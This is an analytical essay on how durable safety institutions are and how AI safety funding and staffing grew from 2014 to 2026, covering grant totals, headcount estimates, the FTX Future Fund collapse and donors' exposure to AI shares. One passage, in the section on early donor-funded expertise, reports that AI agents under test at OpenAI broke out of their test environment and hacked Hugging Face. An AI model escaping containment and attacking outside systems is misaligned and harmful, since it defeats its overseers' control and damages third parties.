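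A programme that lasts can also do harm. The National Flood Insurance Program has had a legal basis since 1968 and a steady supply of customers, because people with federally backed mortgages in flood zones must buy insurance. But Birkland writes that the government set premiums too low, which encouraged people to build in places that flood. The programme's customers and property developers still had good reasons to defend it.

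The groups that sustain a safety body can also push it towards their own interests. Purchases of one manufacturer's anthrax vaccine crowded out masks in the American stockpile's budget, INPO answers to the companies it inspects, and the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to check the 737 MAX.

Protection from politicians also has drawbacks. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways so that transport wouldn't become a "political football". As president, he complained that transport policy was fragmented, and he supported a single department. Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, describe small independent agencies as the government's "orphans" and recommend moving them into the executive branch, where they would get more legal and administrative support. Kasdin also points out that locking in money makes it harder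 to close a programme that doesn't work or to pay for a new need.

It is useful for a safety body to last only if someone can still correct it. One way to make this possible is to separate investigation from regulation, as the United States did in aviation.

The hardest objection to answer is that the useful features tend to occur together. The FAA has its own taxes, a statute, a powerful constituency and daily work, and its history doesn't show which of these mattered most. With 13 cases and at least five features, many explanations would fit the table.

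Lewis's data on more than 400 agencies also can't show how much each protection adds. Only 59 agencies had leaders with fixed terms and 23 had party limits, and many of those had both. Lewis got similar results after combining the features into a single index, which supports the claim that protected agencies last longer.

Political support could also explain both an agency's protections and its survival, because a Congress that cares about a problem may create a well-protected agency and then keep funding it. Lewis controlled for the type of work and for political conditions when each agency began, but had no direct measure of how strongly outside groups supported the agency. Patashnik's theory suggests that this outside support may be the most important factor.

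Comparing programs within the same government rules out some explanations. Congress funded both BARDA and the hospital grants, the same department ran them, and both operated during Ebola and COVID-19, so their different outcomes can't be due to the country or the shock. But the two programs differ in what they buy and in who defends them, and either difference could explain the outcomes.

### A checklist for a new safety body

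These questions can help to judge whether a new safety body will last, whatever risk it deals with.

1. Could one official close it or let its staff drift away without a vote? The evidence that statutes help American agencies survive is fairly strong, since it comes from hundreds of agencies. It is much weaker for protecting budgets, and it may not apply as well in parliamentary systems.
2. Does its money come from a source that continues when people stop worrying? There is moderate evidence for this, from Kasdin's research on federal programmes and from aviation and nuclear power.
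3. Would an organised group lose something definite if it closed? Patashnik's cases and the contrast between BARDA and the hospital grants provide moderate evidence. Nobody in the research above measured this across a large number of agencies.
4. Do experts outside the body work on the same risk between disasters? The evidence is suggestive but limited, because it rests mainly on earthquakes and hurricanes, which differ in many other ways.
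5. Do people use it in an ordinary year? There is weak evidence that this keeps skills alive, mostly from aviation and the contrast between Taiwan and Canada. The hospital grants count against the idea that it protects funding.
6. If its first money is temporary, does someone have to decide on permanent funding before it runs out? The CDC's work abroad after Ebola is encouraging, but it is only one case.
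7. Can someone independent of both the body and the industry it watches find out whether it is doing its job, and publish the answer? The failures at Davis-Besse and Boeing are good reasons to want this. There is little evidence that it makes a body last longer, and a critical report might even shorten its life.

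## Measuring AI safety money and staff, 2014 to 2026

The AI safety field spent less than $2 million in 2014, and donors gave it roughly $550 million in 2025. The number of people working on AI safety full time grew from a few dozen in 2017 to about 1,100 in 2025. Nobody has kept a consistent record over the whole period, so any series has to join estimates that cover different things. Better counting explains some of the apparent growth.

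### Spending up to 2023

The earliest figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and its donors provided much of the field's early money. The centre added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did nearly all of this work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes.

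| Year | Estimate ($ million) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | Spending by the two institutes |
| 2015 | 3.28 | Spending, including some company research |
| 2016 | 6.56 | The same |
| 2017 | 10.5 | The same, forecast in February 2017 |
| 2019 | about 40 | Spending connected with effective altruism |
| 2023 | about 80 | Grants by three funders |
| 2025 | about 554 | Grants by eight funders |
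| 2026 | about 1,780 | Grants that nine funders were expected to make |

These amounts are not adjusted for inflation, but the growth is so large that inflation hardly matters. People often quote $9 million for 2017, though the centre's forecast was $10.5 million, which it called a very loose guess. The careers charity 80,000 Hours made the 2019 estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord put 2020 spending at between $10 million and $50 million, so it could have risen slightly or fallen sharply from the year before.

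The rows also differ in how the money is dated. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count money in the year organisations spent it. For example, it spread a round of research grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015 over later years, with 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest after that. In the figures for 2023 onward, a grant is counted in the year the funder awards it.

A single grant can make these two methods produce very different totals. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in general support. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety that year came to about $43 million, four times the centre's forecast for the whole field's spending. OpenAI could also spend the $30 million on building AI, so it is debatable how much of it belongs in the total.

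The $80 million for 2023 consists of $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants. This total excludes AI companies' own safety research. By one estimate, that research cost $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture. The estimate multiplies a guess at the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover overheads. Adding the companies' spending and a $10 million research programme at the National Science Foundation brings the 2023 total to about $120 million.

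University research is even harder to count. One estimate of its yearly contribution ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much related work is included, such as research on the reliability of AI systems.

### The jump in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It made almost three-quarters of the grants in the 2025 total, so any mistake about its grants affects the whole series. The 2026 column shows what people expected as of July 2026.

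| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Smaller funds | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

The total for 2026 is probably too high. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), and about half of that will go to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. AI safety could receive $1 billion only if Coefficient's other programmes, such as those on farm animals and pandemics, got almost nothing.

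Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Its running total of money moved to AI safety rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, an increase of $177 million in six months. Doubling that, on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first, gives Longview's figure of about $350 million. A few large gifts could account for much of the increase.

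The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion across several causes in 2026. The $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. A narrow definition of AI safety would exclude some of this spending.

Even on cautious assumptions, giving in 2026 would total about $870 million, over 50% more than in 2025. This estimate assumes that Coefficient spends $600 million on AI safety, Longview's donors give nothing after June, the OpenAI Foundation contributes nothing, and the other established funders don't increase their giving.

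### A range for 2025

Four problems affect the 2025 total, and they don't all push it in the same direction.

When donors give to small funds that regrant the money, a total that includes both steps counts it twice. In 2022, about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy. Some of the money Longview directs may also appear in another funder's total.

The $400 million is the sum of 226 public grants from Coefficient. Coefficient doesn't publish all of its grants, and the size of the rest is unknown. But the public list includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so some of the $400 million may have gone to risks other than AI.

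Many grants also cover several years. TNW reports that Coefficient awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a safety research group, in November 2025. That is 9% of Coefficient's total for the year. A 2025 list of safety organisations gives Redwood 10 staff, which would make the grant worth $3.7 million a person. Either Redwood is much larger than that or most of the money is for later years, and probably both.

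Estimates of company safety spending depend on whom one counts as safety staff and how much computing one assumes they use. The table shows how these assumptions change the total, in millions of dollars.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Grants by the eight funders | 554 | 554 |
| Money counted twice | −49 | 0 |
| Money for later years | −100 | 0 |
| Coefficient's grants for other risks | −30 | 0 |
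| Coefficient's unpublished grants | 0 | +100 |
| Safety research inside companies | +51 | +373 |
| Total | 426 | 1,027 |

The low case assumes that all the money from the smaller funds and half of Longview's appears elsewhere in the list. It also assumes that a net $100 million of Coefficient's grants pays for later years, after subtracting earlier grants that organisations were still spending, and that 10% of the remaining $300 million went to other risks. It counts 85 company researchers at $600,000 each. The high case assumes that Coefficient's unpublished grants equal a quarter of its public ones, and that companies employ 373 safety staff at $1 million each, including computing.

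These figures are guesses, especially those for unpublished grants and computing. They add up to roughly $0.4 billion to $1 billion of spending in 2025, not counting government institutes or university research paid for by ordinary science funders. The companies account for more than half of the gap between the low and high totals, so a better count of their staff and computing would narrow the range more than a better list of grants.

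### Counting the people

The most detailed public headcounts are two lists of organisations that the same person compiled in 2022 and 2025. Each gives an estimate of the full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on AI safety at each organisation, so two people working half-time count as one. The method has three steps:

1. Find as many organisations working on AI safety as possible.
2. Estimate the FTEs at each one from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications.
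3. Work out how many people the organisations had in earlier years, and fit a curve to the totals.

The 2022 list also included about 90 people who worked independently or at unlisted organizations. "Technical" work here means research on AI systems themselves, and "non-technical" work covers policy, governance and advocacy.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
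| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The growth rates come from the first and last figures. For the total,

(1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) − 1 = 0.40

The growth rate depends heavily on the 2022 figure, which is uncertain. The unrounded estimate was 363, with a range of 140 to 761. Growth would be only 13% a year starting from 761, but 99% starting from 140. The range of 140 to 761 is too wide, because it adds up the lowest guess for every organisation and then the highest, and the errors would partly cancel out. Another estimate from December 2022 also came to about 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000. But one of the three methods it combined used the 2022 list, so the two estimates aren't independent.

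The curve fitted to the 2025 technical list shows growth of 21% a year, compared with 26% from the endpoints. One reason is that the curve starts in 2010, not 2022. The other is that the third step uses a shortcut, which gives every organisation its 2025 staff in every year since it was founded. This makes the early numbers too high and the curve too flat. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, but the Centre for Effective Altruism thought DeepMind had three or four at the end of 2016.

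The 2022 version used a different simplifying assumption, that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size, and produced a growth rate of 28%. The fitted rates therefore depend heavily on how one fills in the missing history. The endpoints are a better guide to recent growth, provided the two lists cover the same organisations.

### New organisations or a longer list?

The 2022 and 2025 lists don't cover the same organisations, so the table sorts the staff on the 2025 lists by whether their employer was on the 2022 list. It excludes the 90 people in the "other" categories of 2022, because the 2025 lists have no such category.

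| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 staff at organisations on the 2022 list | 197 | 76 |
| 2025 staff at those same organisations | 233 | 166 |
| 2025 staff at organisations that existed by 2022 but weren't on the list | 143 | 128 |
| 2025 staff at organisations that began this work after 2022 | 238 | 195 |
| 2025 total | 614 | 489 |

As a group, the technical organisations on the first list barely grew. Anthropic's safety team went from 15 to 40 by these estimates, but others shrank, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed. Most of the growth was in organisations that began after 2022, such as the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research.

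The 271 people in the third row shouldn't all count as growth, since many of them were probably doing this work in 2022. If their organisations were already at their 2025 size in 2022, technical staff grew by 22% a year and non-technical staff by 34%. If the organisations were half that size, the rates were 32% and 52%. The published 26% for technical staff falls between the two estimates, but the published 71% for non-technical staff looks too high. For the whole field, the range is 27% to 39%, a little below the published 40%.

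Part of the non-technical growth also comes from more generous estimates. The estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, rose from 4 people to 25. A staff member said that the centre studies a very wide range of questions about AI and that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would make the figure about 6.

### What the 2025 count leaves out

The most important criticism is that the lists count only people at organisations known for AI safety, so they miss many who do safety research elsewhere. A university researcher who tests ways to make language models behave reliably may never use the phrase "AI safety". Critics also noted that the lists include few Chinese institutes and leave out many university programmes on "responsible AI". The person who compiled the lists agreed that they measure employment at AI safety organisations and are only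 a rough guide to the size of the field.

The lists also contain simpler mistakes. Apart Research, which runs research events and a fellowship, appeared twice on the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. The table above uses only the larger entry. This makes little difference to the total, but the fourfold gap between the two guesses suggests how rough the individual estimates are.

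Company teams are probably the largest source of error. The 2025 lists have 105 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including 20 who work on governance. These numbers are based partly on the names on the companies' safety papers and the topics in their research plans. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough count of about 373 safety staff at four leading AI companies, including roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Some of the difference must come from definitions, since a company may count people who filter harmful chatbot answers as safety staff. Using Olson's figure in place of the 105 would raise the 2025 total from 1,100 to about 1,370.

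The low estimate is about 1,000 staff, roughly 100 below the full count, because it includes only a quarter of the 130 people listed in 2025 at six broad bodies. These bodies include the Leverhulme Centre and the European AI Office, which has many duties besides severe risks. The high estimate is about 2,200, based on the assumption that the 2025 lists missed half of the field, as the 2022 list appears to have done. The 2022 list covered organisations with 273 staff and missed others that had 271 by 2025.

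Estimates by people who know the field fall within or near this range of 1,000 to 2,200. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. That covers only part of AI safety, so it implies a somewhat larger field than the 2025 lists do. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number working on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He says 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from an expert forecaster, but they remain unpublished. There is still no careful public count for 2026.

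### Safety compared with AI development

AI companies hired much faster than safety organisations in the year after ChatGPT's release. The Information reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 during 2023, and Anthropic from 85 to 300. Their combined staff more than doubled in less than a year, while the safety field grew by perhaps a third. A small minority of the new employees worked on safety. The 373 safety staff in Olson's figures made up 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people at the four companies.

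The gap in money was wider. The Information reported that by late 2023 OpenAI had raised $11 billion and Anthropic more than $7 billion. The three main funders gave $80 million to AI safety that year, less than 0.5% of that total. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the companies raised their money over several years and spent some of it on safety. But even the high estimate for all AI safety spending in 2025, which includes the companies' own research, is only about 6% of what the two companies had raised by late 2023.

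Safety looks less far behind when measured by published research. The number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, or about 41% a year, similar to the growth in safety staff. But the companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish little of their work on making AI more capable, so this comparison doesn't show that safety work is keeping up with those systems.

### Growth after ChatGPT

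ChatGPT came out late enough in 2022 for that year to serve as the baseline for staff. Technical hiring shows little sign of speeding up afterwards. The 2022 model, which extended the earlier trend, predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, while the revised 2025 list had 604. The difference of 120 is smaller than the 143 people at organisations that the 2022 list had missed. But the 2025 list left out about 80 independent researchers and others counted in 2022, so technical growth may have been slightly faster than before.

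Founding dates also suggest that the expansion started earlier. Technical organisations founded in 2021 had 110 staff in total by 2025, those founded in 2022 had 127, and those founded in 2023 had 136. Organisations founded in 2024 had 83 and those founded in 2025 had 24, but they have had less time to hire, and the list was finished before the end of 2025.

The longer record suggests that percentage growth in staff slowed after 2022. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025, a rise of 3,000%. That implies about 35 people in 2017. Growth from 35 to 400 in 2022 would be 63% a year, compared with 40% from 2022 to 2025. Early counts probably missed people, which would exaggerate the first rate, and a small field can grow by a large percentage by adding only a few people.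 The average number of people added each year rose from about 73 between 2017 and 2022 to about 233 between 2022 and 2025.

ChatGPT's effect is clearer in policy work. About 40% of the non-technical staff in 2025 (195 people) worked at organisations that began this work after 2022, and 75 of them were at two government bodies, the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. But much of the apparent jump in staff comes from counting a longer list of organisations.

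Spending grew in a different pattern from staff. Based on the first and last figures for each period, it grew by about 94% a year from 2014 to 2016 and 83% from 2016 to 2019, then only 19% from 2019 to 2023. From 2023 to 2025 it grew by more than 160% a year. Some of that last increase arises because the 2025 total includes more funders and more kinds of grants, but this can hardly explain a sevenfold rise in two years. Funding growth therefore sped up after ChatGPT's release, but most of the increase came more than a year later.

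Training has grown quickly as well. AI safety research fellowships expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. At 40% annual growth, the field would add 440 jobs in a year if it now has 1,100, or 880 if it has 2,200. Some fellows are still students, and others already have jobs or attend more than one programme, so fewer than 2,000 will be looking for work. The numbers still resemble those in American physics before its job market collapsed, when universities were training people for jobs that would exist only if the field kept growing. Organisations also report a shortage of experienced researchers to supervise the newcomers, so more money wouldn't immediately create jobs for all of them.

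None of the headcounts shows a fall in total staff, but they could easily have missed one, because only two are detailed and the figures between them are reconstructions. Grants apparently fell. Open Philanthropy gave about $82 million for technical safety in 2021 and $46 million for all AI safety in 2023. The two figures may be based on different ways of classifying grants, and the 2021 figure includes several years' money for some groups, such as $11 million over five years for a research centre at Berkeley. The FTX Future Fund gave AI safety an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022, then shut down that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Some groups had to return their grants.

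The number of staff rose between 2022 and 2025 despite these losses. By 2025 Coefficient alone was giving almost five times as much as in 2021. Another rise is expected in 2026, so the surge has no peak yet from which to calculate a retention ratio.

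## Philanthropic funders and the AI boom, 2022 to 2026

Private donors pay for most AI safety work outside the AI companies. Because they don't answer to voters, they could in principle keep funding work on a risk after the public loses interest in it. A few donors supported the field for years before it was popular, but their giving fell around the time of ChatGPT's release, just as interest in AI was growing quickly. Much of the new money on its way comes from shares in AI companies, so the field's income could soon depend on the value of those shares.

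### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns*.

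The Future Fund aimed to make grants quickly. It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to give away on its behalf, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. By the end of June 2022, it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million (Beckstead et al., 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). AI accounted for 76 of these but only $20 million. Many of the grants were small sums for students or people changing careers.

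The fund gave roughly $60 million a year to AI safety, about three-quarters of what the field's three main funders gave combined in 2023.

In November 2022, FTX couldn't repay its customers. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In an open letter, the staff wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

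FTX's customers were the main victims. The grantees hurt most were probably those who had quit a job or hired staff because of a promised grant. Groups that had already received money could also lose it, because a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover its gifts. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to return about $27 million.

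Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, filled part of the gap. It invited applications from people whose FTX grants had never arrived and from those who wanted to set FTX's money aside for its creditors, though it didn't promise to fund them. It also paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas, which included AI safety and pandemics. With FTX gone, more projects would compete for the same money, so it would have to reject a larger share of them. Its own capital had also shrunk, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. The pause ended after about 11 weeks, when Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, announced new guidance on which grants to make.

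Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments, which steadied the income of groups it already funded. It paused grants to new groups and then held them to a higher standard. Its grants for AI safety were apparently much smaller in 2023 than in 2021. They followed the donors' wealth, which had fallen while public concern about AI rose.

### Paying for experts before anyone asked for them

Donors look more like a steadying force over a longer period. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says people found the organization's interest in AI safety really weird ten years ago. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who didn't need a disaster or a popular chatbot to persuade them.

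Some of that early money paid for expertise that became useful later. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW. Berger told Smith that such groups clearly wouldn't exist without donors. He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right about Redwood, since governments and companies had shown little sign of paying for a group like it.

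This resembles Birkland's account of earthquake policy, in which a community of specialists already existed when Congress was ready to act. Donors can build such a community between disasters, when legislators have little reason to.

Coefficient's giving has also grown faster since the lean year of 2023. According to the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), it directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, and was preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

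### When the largest funder leaves

Coefficient gave almost three-quarters of the grant money counted for 2025. Without that money, the other funders would have needed to give 3.6 times as much to keep the total the same. Benjamin Todd estimates that many AI safety groups get around 80% of their budgets from Coefficient.

Nuclear security has already been in this position. The MacArthur Foundation had funded research on nuclear weapons policy since the 1980s, and by the late 2010s it supplied close to half of the field's private money, but in 2021 it announced that it would stop funding this work.

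MacArthur had made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", a small set of programmes with very ambitious goals. The nuclear programme's goal concerned the materials that countries and terrorists need to make nuclear weapons. ORS Impact, a consultancy, evaluated the programme and found that grantees had made some progress, but it couldn't see a clear path from their work to the goal. That was a hard test to pass because the goal depended on governments, and relations between the nuclear powers were getting worse. Someone could have read the evaluation as a reason to set a more modest goal and keep paying the experts.

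The foundation gave its grantees notice and some final grants, so they were treated far better than FTX's grantees. But it had supplied 45% of the field's money, and the remaining donors didn't give the 82% more needed to replace it. Russia invaded Ukraine within a year of the announcement, so the field was losing its biggest private funder just as people began to worry about nuclear war again. One new funder, the FTX Future Fund, gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, partly for work on nuclear weapons policy, but the fund collapsed before the end of 2022.

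An evaluation like MacArthur's could easily go badly for AI safety too, because the field's main benefit would also be a catastrophe that doesn't happen, and much of its success depends on companies and governments that grantees don't control.

Coefficient is less likely to leave altogether. Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give away nearly all of their money during their lifetimes and are increasing their giving. But by early 2025 their foundation, Good Ventures, had already stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether AI systems could be sentient and the work of some groups linked to the rationalist community, an online movement that worried about AI long before most people did. These may have been good decisions, but a change in one donor's priorities does as much damage as a crash to a group that gets 80% of its budget from that donor.

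### Donors who own AI shares

The next large group of donors made its money from AI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that emerged from OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, owns roughly a quarter of the company. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees have promised shares to charity.

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that these three sources would hold about $370 billion for charity. Spending 10% of that a year would come to $37 billion. In the interview with Smith, Berger put the annual amount at roughly $40 billion and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. The figure covers all causes, including global health, and nobody has pledged that amount for AI safety.

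The 10% is debatable. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, even after very public campaigns for them to give more. Many put their money in a donor-advised fund, which gives them an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for passing the money on to a charity. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that some accounts could still pay out nothing for decades. At a 5% payout, the usual minimum for a private foundation, the $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year, about half of Ransohoff's figure.

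Reich also said that 10% might be too low, because donors who believe AI will transform the world within ten years have little reason to save for later.

Berger's own main doubt about the estimate was that it depends on the value of "two specific and potentially volatile companies". Share prices were indeed volatile in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Anthropic sold its first public shares on November 19 at $83 each. They closed 17% higher that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Within a week they were below $83, and by December 4 they were about 45% above that price, Fortune reported.

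These swings are very large compared with donations to AI safety. A valuation of $1.75 trillion at about $97 a share implies 18 billion shares. By one estimate, each founder owned about 1.8% of the company earlier in 2026, and new shares have since reduced that. If each now owns 1.6%, their pledges total about 1.6 billion shares. Each one-dollar move in the share price would then change the value of those pledges by $1.6 billion, almost three times what donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

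Grants will change far less than that from week to week. Founders and staff usually can't sell for some months after a listing, they may take years to decide what to support, and their pledges aren't legally binding. A foundation with a fixed payout rate also spends only a small part of its assets each year. These delays and low payouts smooth out short swings in the market, but they offer little protection against a lasting crash.

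### What a crash would do

In October 2026 Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, wrote a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy. He published it a month later, with comments from about five people, as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). The first question was how likely companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and got an estimate of 10%. The commenter's own guess would have been higher, if anything. The estimate is informal, but big falls in technology shares aren't rare. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022.

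A 10% chance of losing 80% lowers the average outcome by only 8%. That wouldn't matter much to a foundation that could wait for a recovery, but a research group with six months of savings might not survive the loss.

Chen suspects that older donors are heavily exposed too. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested early in Anthropic. If so, a crash would reduce the field's existing income as well as hoped-for donations.

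One of Chen's commenters suggested that this might be fine, because a crash would mean that AI was advancing more slowly and funding would be "worth much less in that world". Some donors hold AI shares for a similar reason. If AI advances very fast, their shares will be worth most when the danger is greatest and donations are most useful. TNW argues the opposite, that a crash would shrink the budget for checking AI just as the case for checking it got stronger.

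Which of them is right depends on the cause of the crash.

| Cause of the crash | Effect on the need for AI safety work |
|---|---|
| AI stops improving everywhere | Falls, or becomes less urgent |
| AI keeps improving, but companies can't earn enough from it | Little change at first |
| A recession or higher interest rates | Falls somewhat, if companies build fewer data centres |
| A rival overtakes the companies whose shares donors own | Little change |
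| A serious accident involving AI | Rises |

Donors lose money in every row of the table, but the need clearly falls only in the first. It falls partly in the third, because companies that can't raise money can't train such large models. Another commenter asked whether a crash would also mean that Chinese developers had stalled, and Chen thought it probably would. That seems right if AI has hit a technical limit, but much less so if American investors have only lost confidence.

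The last big fall in technology shares is a reason not to rely on the more comforting interpretation. Nvidia's shares hit their 2022 low in October, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investors had become pessimistic about technology in general, which gave them very little indication of how AI was about to develop.

A crash could also damage the field's reputation. People who had warned about powerful AI might seem to have believed the companies' hype, and politicians would have an excuse to drop the subject. But laid-off engineers would be easier to hire, so the remaining money might fund more work.

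### One model of the coming money

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, July 2026) models how much money might reach AI safety by 2035. The model is one person's spreadsheet, and Chuzeville presents it as a scenario, not a forecast. Chuzeville starts with the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' wealth, then estimates how much of this the owners can turn into cash, how much they will give each year, and how much of that will go to AI safety, narrowly defined. Chuzeville also estimates separately how much money the field could use well.

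| $ billion a year | 2025 | 2027 | 2028 | 2033 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding target | 0.22 | 0.41 | 6.84 | about 6.84 | about 6.84 |
| What the field could use well | | | 0.92 | at least 6.84 | 14.86 |

The money arrives almost all at once in 2028, and the field spends five years catching up. At the end of 2032, about $20 billion is unspent.

The date of the jump is already doubtful. In the model, both sources of money become cash in 2028, but Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its founders may be able to give large sums in 2027. That would split the single jump into two smaller ones, a year or more apart.

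The founders are also richer than the model assumed. It values their pool at $78.3 billion, but at the closing price on the first day of trading, the 1.6 billion pledged shares were worth about $157 billion. The value doubled in four months and could halve as quickly.

The weakest part of the model is its assumptions about what donors will choose to fund. It assumes that the OpenAI Foundation will give $3.17 billion a year to AI safety, about thirteen times the $250 million the foundation might spend in 2026 on AI resilience, a broader category. It also assumes that the Anthropic founders will give AI safety $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7% of their pool. If they give away 10% of the pool annually, nearly half of that giving would have to go to AI safety. At most 40% of Coefficient's giving went to AI safety in 2025, and Coefficient has cared about AI safety for longer than almost any other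 large donor.

The limit of $0.92 billion on what the field can use well in 2028 may be too low. On cautious assumptions, donors will already give about $870 million in 2026. Chuzeville also defines the field more narrowly, so that total for 2025 is only 40% of the $554 million found by a broader count. Adjusting the 2028 limit for this difference would raise it to about $2.3 billion.

The later growth looks optimistic, though. To get from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035, the field's capacity would have to grow by 49% a year for seven years. Its staff grew by between 27% and 39% a year from 2022 to 2025. If capacity grew by 33% a year, the field would catch up with the money around 2035, two years later than in the model, and about $30 billion would accumulate in the meantime. However, spending can grow faster than staff if researchers use more computing power or have AI do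 more of the work.

The number of grantmakers is another possible limit. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are 30 to 60 worldwide. Coefficient's technical team made more than $140 million in grants in 2025 with about three grant investigators, or about $47 million per investigator. At that rate, $6.84 billion would take around 150 grantmakers. Finding another 100 good ones would be hard but possible in a couple of years. Experienced research leaders are likely to be scarcer.

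The model also implies that a crash would hurt more in 2033 than before 2028. If both companies lost 80% of their value before 2028, the yearly funding target would drop from $6.84 billion to about $1.4 billion, which is still more than the $0.92 billion the field could use well that year. The same crash in 2033 would leave the field far short of money, because by then it would have grown to need nearly all of the $6.84 billion. Physics was in a similar position in the late 1960s, when it had trained people for a level of spending that didn't last.

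### Ways to steady the money

The $20 billion of unspent money could protect the field in a crash, but only if donors have sold the shares. If they still hold them, an 80% fall in the share price would reduce the $20 billion to $4 billion.

Selling early is a fairly inexpensive way for donors to protect against a crash. Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares and sells half. If the price then doubles, the donor has $150 million instead of $200 million, a quarter less. If it falls by 80%, the donor has $60 million instead of $20 million, three times as much. The smaller gain still matters to donors who want more to spend if AI speeds up. But the field may not be able to use the extra money quickly in that case, while in a crash it would need the money to keep its staff.

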